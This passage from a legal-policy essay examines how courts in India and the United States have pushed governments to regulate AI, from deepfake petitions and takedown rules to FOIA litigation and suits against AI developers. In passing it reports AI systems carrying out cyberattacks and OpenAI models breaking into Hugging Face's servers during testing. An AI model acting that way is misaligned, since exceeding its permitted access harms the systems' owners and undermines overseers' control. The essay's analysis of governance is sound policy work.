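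But the ministry had the same idea earlier. The minister made his promise after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread widely, and before anyone had petitioned the Delhi court. The ministry's March 2024 advice already mentioned labels and permanent metadata. A parliamentary committee on fake news also suggested exploring labels, according to PRS Legislative Research's *SCR Curbing Fake News*. The case is an even weaker explanation for the three-hour limit, because the court had not asked for one and the October draft did not include one. Officials said 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral.

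It is unclear from the record how much the case mattered. The government would probably have regulated deepfakes without it, though perhaps later, since two years passed between the minister's promise and the draft. The committee's final report, if there is one, would be the best evidence. If it recommended what the ministry then proposed, the petitioners could reasonably claim to have shaped the rules.

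### Other petitions

While the committee worked, judges referred other petitioners to it. In May 2025 the Delhi High Court closed a case brought by the broadcaster TV Today and asked the company to send its suggestions to the committee, according to Live Law's *Delhi High Court Closes TV Today's Plea Against Misuse Of Deepfake* (2025).

Nine days later the Supreme Court dealt with a far more ambitious petition from Narendra Kumar Goswami, a lawyer. He wanted the government to make rules within 60 days requiring watermarks on all AI-made content, removal of deepfakes within 24 hours and quarterly audits of AI platforms. He also asked for a national AI regulator under a retired judge, and for a committee that would draft an AI law in 90 days and report to the Court every quarter. In *Narendra Kumar Goswami v. Union of India* (2025), the Court did not rule on any of this. It sent him to join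 Rohilla's case, where it said "effective proceedings" had already taken place.

In December 2025 the Supreme Court closed a petition by Aarati Sah, another lawyer, who wanted a licensing system for AI tools that generate images, video and audio. The judges saw no need to intervene because the government had published draft rules. In their order, they attributed this information to Meta's lawyers, according to Live Law's *'Govt Already Addressing Misuse Of AI-Generated Content'* (2025). The draft covered labels and platforms' duties but did not include a licensing system. The Third Circuit, by contrast, did not drop the chromium case when OSHA announced that it was starting a rulemaking.

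Goswami returned to court in August 2026 with a petition about the government's own use of AI in welfare, policing and surveillance. He wanted ministries to disclose their high-risk systems and audit them for bias. The judges told him "We are not experts" and said the matter was technical and a question of policy, according to The Pioneer's *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026). They told him to send his petition to the government as a set of suggestions, although he had already sent the government suggestions in February. In the United States, a petitioner can sue an agency that fails to respond to a petition for rulemaking.

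The Court gave a similar answer to a petitioner who asked it to recognize a right to protect one's thoughts from manipulation by algorithms. Roy's *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation* reports that the Court called the issue very important but left it to the government.

Only the Gujarat High Court gave a petitioner over deepfakes strong orders, and they were not the ones he had asked for. Vikas Vijay Nair complained that India had no adequate law on deepfakes. The national government replied that the main problem was platforms failing to obey existing law. The state of Gujarat also complained about platforms, but it wanted new rules, including one requiring them to block content immediately when agencies told them to. *Vikas Vijay Nair v. State of Gujarat* (2026) records the national government's statement that one platform had formally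 answered only 13 of 94 notices. But the government's figures also show that the platform had disabled 864 of the 1,160 links in those notices, so its main failing was often that it did not reply formally.

In April 2026 the judges ordered five online platforms to join Sahyog, a government portal through which police and other agencies send removal notices, and to meet the new time limits. The platforms had not yet filed any response. The petition had sought new protections against deepfakes, but the order strengthened the government's existing removal powers. In September the Supreme Court stayed the Gujarat case after the government asked to have it transferred (Jain 2026, *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake*).

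### Have the courts gone too far?

Critics of public interest litigation say judges take over choices that belong to elected governments and lack the staff or knowledge to choose well. Some Indian judges agree. In a 2007 case about jobs at a golf club, two Supreme Court justices warned that judges "must not try to run the Government". Critics also say courts issue orders they cannot supervise. In 2012, fifteen years after the Supreme Court wrote its guidelines on sexual harassment, it found that many states and employers were still not following them properly.

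Defenders reply that courts usually step in where the government has left people without protection. Without the 1997 guidelines, Indian women would have waited another sixteen years for any specific rules on harassment at work. AI raises the same problem. *Regulation By Injunction* (Verma and Luthra, 2026) points out that AI reached Indian courts before India had fully decided how to govern it by law. A court can also get help with supervision. In the bus case, the court relied on an expert authority that the government had set up.

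The criticism seems stronger for AI than it was for buses. Nobody can inspect every video online, and judges who set detailed rules for labels or audits would soon have to revise them. The Delhi High Court's order largely avoided this problem by leaving the decisions to the ministry. But the order required too little. The judges could have set a firm date for the report and required the government to publish and respond to it, without deciding what the rules should contain.

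### Fast removal and free expression

The new rules have led to a different kind of lawsuit, from people who say the government now removes too much. An older procedure lets the government block content only on limited grounds, such as public order, and requires written reasons. The Supreme Court upheld that procedure in 2015 because of these safeguards. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that since 2023 the government has built a second route, which lets police and other agencies demand the removal of anything unlawful under any Indian statute. Agencies sent platforms about 298,000 links between March and July 2026.

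Three hours leaves a platform little time to question such a demand, and a hurried reviewer can mistake a joke or a political parody for a deepfake. The platform also has an incentive to remove posts, since it can lose its safe harbor for leaving up an unlawful one but faces no similar penalty for taking down a lawful one.

The February amendments also require large platforms to use automated tools to block exact copies of material they have already removed on official orders. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, and attributes the increase to this automated matching. The increase is therefore better evidence about the effect of the copying rule than about the effect of the three-hour limit. The total does not show how many restrictions were mistakes.

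Between late September and late November, Meta blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that featured the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, and later restored some of the posts. Instagram, which Meta owns, restricted the account of a well-known political cartoonist. It also took down videos about Supreme Court hearings by the legal news site LiveLaw, which has challenged the copying rule in the Delhi High Court.

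The case for fast removal is strongest for fake intimate images, which can do most of their harm within hours and add little to public debate. It is much weaker for political speech, where wrongly removing a post just before a vote can do as much damage as a fake. The government could have kept the two-hour limit for intimate images and allowed more time for disputes about political posts, with a quick way for users to get lawful posts restored.

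On November 25 an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the automated blocking rule. Meta opposed the petition on December 3, and the court adjourned the case until January 18.

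## US federal agencies: which AI duties a court could enforce

A federal judge in the United States can order an agency to act only if a law requires it to, whereas Indian judges could hear petitions about deepfakes without a statute on the subject. Congress has passed almost no laws that require agencies to act on AI. Federal policy on the most powerful models rests on a presidential order, an unpublished framework and promises from companies.

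### Ninety minutes for Anthropic

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with cybersecurity, on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the order's tasks and deadlines. By July 2, officials had to strengthen the defenses of government computer systems and form a clearinghouse through which the government and companies would find and fix software flaws. By August 1, they had to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release.

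Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order does not define that term, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also rules out using this part of it to create a compulsory license or approval.

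Officials acted roughly on time. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on July 14, twelve days late. An official said on August 3 that the framework was complete, but the White House did not publish it. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that the framework covers only closed models, which outsiders cannot download and modify, and that no single official is in charge of it. Companies met White House staff on August 4 and were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

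The government had already shown that it could act without any framework. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent a directive to the AI developer Anthropic. Within ninety minutes, people worldwide lost access to the company's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The department relied on an export-control power that it had never before used to restrict access to an AI model. It first let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on June 30. OpenAI also agreed that month to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted.

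These events make it hard to take the word "voluntary" literally. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The events also show that the federal government can act very quickly on AI when it wants to, but people outside the government have no comparable way to make it act.

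In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments on independent audits and internal controls, but nobody announced a way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October, Trump created a task force whose head promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That deadline would fall around the end of January 2027, and it too is unenforceable in court.

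### What Congress has passed

Congress had not regulated the development of AI by mid-November, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), and it does not appear to have done so since. It has passed narrower laws, such as a 2025 act that requires online platforms to remove fake intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. That act does not require any agency to write a rule.

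Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced models, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). A bipartisan House draft from June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about dangerous systems (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026). In September, Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

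The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any that passed. He opposed federal legislation as recently as September, although he has expressed some openness to more safeguards. A law that orders an agency to write AI rules is more likely than it was a year ago, but someone suing today cannot rely on one.

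### Dates that only the president can enforce

If officials had ignored the August 1 deadline for the framework, a company or campaign group that sued to enforce it would almost certainly have lost. Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in such documents, the order does not create any right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States".

The suit would probably have failed without that clause too. A court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, and judges generally treat an order like this one as a president's instructions to his own staff. An order can have the force of law if it carries out a power that Congress gave the president, but Executive Order 14409 cites only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws. Some of its tasks are also too vague for a judge to enforce. For instance, the Secretary of Defense had 30 days to "prioritize"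 the defense of his department's systems by taking "appropriate and expeditious action".

Standing would be another obstacle. In August 2026 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to dismiss a suit by states against presidential directives on mail-in ballots. It held that the states could not sue over provisions that bound nobody outside the executive branch (CyberScoop, *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules*, 2026). Those states wanted to block the directives rather than speed them up, but someone asking a judge to enforce a president's internal deadline would face much the same objection.

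A president can also cancel the deadline. President Biden's 2023 order on AI gave agencies some similar tasks, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. If a court had ordered an agency to finish one of those tasks, the revocation would have removed the basis for the court's order.

### The suit for the framework's text

Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan nonprofit, did find a duty it could enforce under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to request federal records. An agency normally has 20 working days to decide whether to release the records and 10 calendar days to decide whether to expedite the request. If it misses a deadline, the requester can sue at once, without arguing about the TRAC factors. The judge reviews a refusal afresh, and the agency has to justify it. The requester needs no injury beyond the refusal.

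On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. It asked them to hurry because each new model would go through the secret process before the public could judge that process. The Office of the National Cyber Director answered that it would need more than 20 days. The Commerce and Treasury departments did not answer the request to hurry, and the White House science office said the group had used the wrong delivery method. On September 1, Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal trial court in Washington, asking for the records by September 30.

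Two weeks later the group narrowed its request, and the government agreed to a timetable. On October 30 the government withheld everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's index of the 60 withheld pages:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31, the day before it was due.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, from May, is the only record the government offered on its legal authority.
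- The other 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a model.

The government argues that releasing the framework could gravely damage national security. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified. The government will have to explain this discrepancy if the case continues. It may have a better argument for withholding the partners' names, which it says come from companies' confidential customer lists. No judge appears to have ruled on these arguments yet.

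The government took twelve weeks to respond in full, which is quick for a FOIA request, and the lawsuit probably helped. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer even a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Protect Democracy is now where Coinbase was after the SEC refused its petition. It has a prompt answer and must next argue about whether the agency's reasons are good enough. Its position is stronger than Coinbase's because the judge owes the agency less deference. Even so, winning would only get it the document and would not make the government test any model.

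### Four suits that people might bring

People who want rules rather than records would need to rely on the agencies' ordinary powers. Congress has given agencies authority over cars, medical devices and deceptive business practices, and that authority covers products containing AI. But it is hard to find a duty that requires an agency to write a particular rule.

| | Automated driving | AI medical devices | Companion chatbots | Frontier models |
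|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | NHTSA | FDA | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Commerce Department |
| Discrete duty to write an AI rule | No | No | No | No |
| Date set by Congress | None | Only for decisions on individual devices | None | None |
| Time to answer a petition | 120 days | 180 days, but an interim reply counts | No fixed time | No fixed time |
| Likely plaintiff | Someone regularly exposed to the vehicles | A patient who needs repeated scans | The family of a child who still uses one | A company that AI agents have hacked |
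| What a suit could win | An answer | An answer | An answer, after a long wait | Very little |

The law tells the Secretary of Transportation to set vehicle safety standards but does not mention automated driving, so a court would probably find that duty too general to enforce. Congress was more specific in 2021, when it ordered a rule on technology that detects drunk drivers, due in November 2024. Unlike the backup camera law, this one capped any extension at three years. NHTSA missed the original deadline. For automated driving, an outsider's best tool is a petition, which the statute requires NHTSA to grant or deny within 120 days. If NHTSA denies the petition, it must publish its reasons.

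A campaign group might struggle to establish standing. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit dismissed Public Citizen's challenge to a rule on tire pressure monitors because the group had not shown that the rule substantially raised its members' risk of a crash. A cyclist who shares the road with driverless taxis every day would have a stronger case for standing. Someone injured by a driverless taxi in the past might lack standing unless they still faced some risk, since a future rule cannot undo the injury.

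The FDA has firm deadlines for individual medical devices. It must decide on the most common kind of application within 90 days, so a company waiting for approval of a program that reads X-rays could show that the agency had missed a clear deadline. But *Barr* would count against the company, because the court in that case refused to move one applicant to the front of the queue. A patient would more likely want a general rule, such as one requiring manufacturers to check whether a program stays accurate as hospitals change their scanners. No statute requires the FDA to make that rule. The FDA's own regulations require it to respond to a petition within 180 days, but the response can be a letter explaining why it has not decided. The petitioner could then sue over the delay, and the risk to health would strengthen the case.

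Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, have the most obvious victims, and families have already sued developers over suicides. The FTC "may" make rules against unfair or deceptive practices, but nothing obliges it to, and it has to follow a slower procedure than most agencies. It has no deadline for answering petitions, so a petitioner would have to argue under TRAC that the delay had become unreasonable. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic for possible consumer protection violations, but under *Heckler v. Chaney* it is largely free to drop the matter. New York has moved faster, banning twelve kinds of unsafe chatbot features for minors in October, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, as Bot Mutiny reports.

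Federal agencies have almost no duties on frontier models that a court could enforce. The Commerce Department's standards institute tests models but has no power to regulate them. Its export-control bureau does have power, and has used it on Anthropic, but Congress exempted export controls from the parts of the APA on petitions and court review. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, could easily show an injury, since OpenAI's models broke into its servers during testing in July, but it could not point to a rule that any agency had a duty to write.

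The suit over automated driving is therefore the best of these four, and it would most likely lead to a published refusal within about four months. A court would review that refusal deferentially. The petitioner might learn something useful from the reasons but would not have a rule.

### A duty that a court could enforce

A statute could fill the gap for frontier models. In plain words, it might read:

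1. Within twelve months, the Secretary of Commerce shall issue a final rule setting the safety tests that developers must run before releasing a covered model, and the results they must publish. The rule shall define covered models by what they can do, such as carry out a cyberattack without human help. Every year after that, the Secretary shall revise the rule or publish reasons for keeping it.
2. The Secretary may not extend these dates, and review by the White House does not suspend them.
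3. If no rule is in force on time, a developer that spent more than $1 billion on computing in the previous year may not release a new model until an outside evaluator has tested it for dangerous abilities and the developer has published a summary. This ban ends when the rule takes effect.
4. Thirty days after a missed date, any state, any developer and anyone denied the published results may sue in the D.C. Circuit. The court shall order the Secretary to act within six months. It may consider the department's workload only when it chooses the date.
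5. Congress provides $100 million a year for this work, and the Secretary may not spend the money on anything else.

The numbers are illustrative, but each clause is meant to prevent a failure from an earlier case. The Secretary of Transportation kept moving his own deadline for backup cameras while the White House held the draft. The FEC could not obey a court after it lost its quorum, so this duty falls on a single official. The requirement to publish results is partly there to help plaintiffs establish standing, because a person denied information that the law promises has a more particular injury than someone who shares a small risk from a dangerous model with everybody else. The Supreme Court has recently become stricter about injuries based on denied information, so a state that has to protect its own computer systems might be the safer plaintiff.

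The third clause, a hammer provision, is probably the most important part because it would give the largest developers a reason to want the department to finish. They would also probably challenge the ban in court, perhaps on free speech grounds.

Twelve months is short for a technical rule, and the drug approval studies suggest that officials make more mistakes close to a deadline. The annual review would let the department start with a few tests and add others later. The default would protect the public in the meantime, provided there were enough qualified evaluators. If there weren't, it would become a ban on new models from the largest companies, and Congress might want to decide openly whether to impose one. A greater danger is that an unwilling Secretary would issue a weak rule on time to switch off the default. The companies would have no reason to object, and a court could overturn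 the rule only if it was unreasonable or conflicted with the statute. More detailed minimum tests would reduce that risk, but they would become outdated sooner.

A statute that defined covered models by their size or design could become outdated as the technology advances. In September Mike Johnson, then the Speaker of the House, said that advances had "rendered obsolete" a congressional task force's earlier AI proposals. The draft instead defines covered models by their dangerous abilities and requires the Secretary to reconsider the definition by a court-enforceable deadline each year. Congress would have to state clearly that the Secretary has the power to define the term. Otherwise, after *Loper Bright*, a company could ask a judge to rule that the definition did not cover a new kind of model each time one appeared. The default's spending threshold would also become outdated as computing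 gets cheaper, but the threshold would matter only while the rule was late.

The last objection is that litigants would set the department's priorities. This happened at the EPA because it had dozens of overdue duties and no separate staff for each. The draft creates one main duty with its own budget, so a suit would disrupt other work less. It could still pull staff from decisions about chip exports, because few people understand AI models well enough to write these tests and the department needs them for both jobs. But Congress would have set that priority itself by giving the tests a deadline and a budget.

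No drafting can prevent a later Congress from postponing the dates, as EU lawmakers did with the AI Act.

### Suing the companies instead

Public Citizen spent decades asking courts to make agencies act. On November 12, 2026, it and three other nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued five AI developers directly. They asked the San Francisco Superior Court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from building or deploying any new models.

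The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's use of property such as computer systems. They point to cyberattacks by AI systems and to the companies' statements that the technology could someday destroy humanity. According to ABC News, they say they were injured because they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory of standing in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against an insurer, so the plaintiffs may find it easier to establish standing than they would in federal court.

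The remedy is a bigger problem. A judge who ruled for the nonprofits would have to decide, without a regulator's standard, which models count as new and what makes one safe enough to release. California courts can decline unfair competition cases that would require them to settle complex policy questions better left to lawmakers or an agency. The nonprofits can correctly answer that no agency is handling this question, but that may make a judge more nervous about deciding it alone. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside tests before release, seems more realistic than a freeze, though even that is a lot to ask of one trial court.

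State attorneys general have an easier case because they enforce their states' consumer protection laws and don't need to prove an injury of their own. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly claim that the company told parents and other users its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a separate claim about testing autonomous agents. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. It later tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

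These suits can produce something close to regulation. In August, 52 attorneys general settled with Meta over harm to children on social media (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, limit teenagers' use of its platforms at night, verify ages and let an independent auditor check its compliance. Most of the delay suits against agencies achieved less. The settlement came eight days after a trial began, much as NHTSA issued its camera rule the day before a hearing.

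But the litigation against social media companies had been under way since 2022. A settlement also binds only the company that signs it, and the public has no chance to comment on the terms. The attorneys general chose claims that fit existing consumer law, so their lawsuits can address what a chatbot tells a teenager much better than what the next model might be able to do.

### Why private suits may also be too slow

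Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks people should not expect litigation to govern AI. In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026), he points out that several basic legal questions, including whether a company may train a model on copyrighted text, were obvious when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By one count, plaintiffs had filed 105 copyright suits against AI companies by this May. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and the case had passed 1,300 docket entries with no trial court decision expected soon.

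He mainly argues that delay changes the result. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue roughly doubled to nearly $20 billion, while the Times case moved from a dispute about output logs to one about an expert's deposition. The more money and business depend on a practice, the harder it is for a judge to declare it illegal, even if the legal arguments are evenly balanced. Delay doesn't always favor AI companies, because a hospital that cannot tell who would be liable for a mistake may decide not to use an AI tool.

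The argument is persuasive for copyright, where a ruling against training could threaten the whole industry, but weaker for disputes in which a judge can act early. In a case Wilf-Townsend mentions, Anthropic quickly won a temporary order after the Defense Department labeled it a supply chain risk. In August a judge ruled that the government's actions had been "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Anthropic was probably helped by challenging a specific, recent decision against it. The nonprofits want a judge to stop an entire industry, which is much closer to the copyright cases.

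Wilf-Townsend suggests that lawmakers rely more on agencies' rules and enforcement, set clear lines for liability or safe harbors for companies that follow them, use competent outside auditors, and change court procedures so that cases move faster. He also wants judges to use the powers they already have and to ask whether another year of collecting evidence is worth the wait. Relying on agencies can also be slow. OSHA took almost three years to write one rule, even under court supervision. His advice to judges fits lawsuits over agency delay particularly well, because the main facts are a few dates and the agency's reasons. Even so, the suit over the FEC's unanswered petition took 27 months to reach a ruling.

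The products change much faster than that. Protect Democracy said in its September complaint that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had been releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, and that this pace seemed to be continuing. A developer that released one every two months would have released about thirteen while the FEC case was pending. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September to slow development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. But a pause in training takes time to slow releases, because a company can still release models it has already trained.
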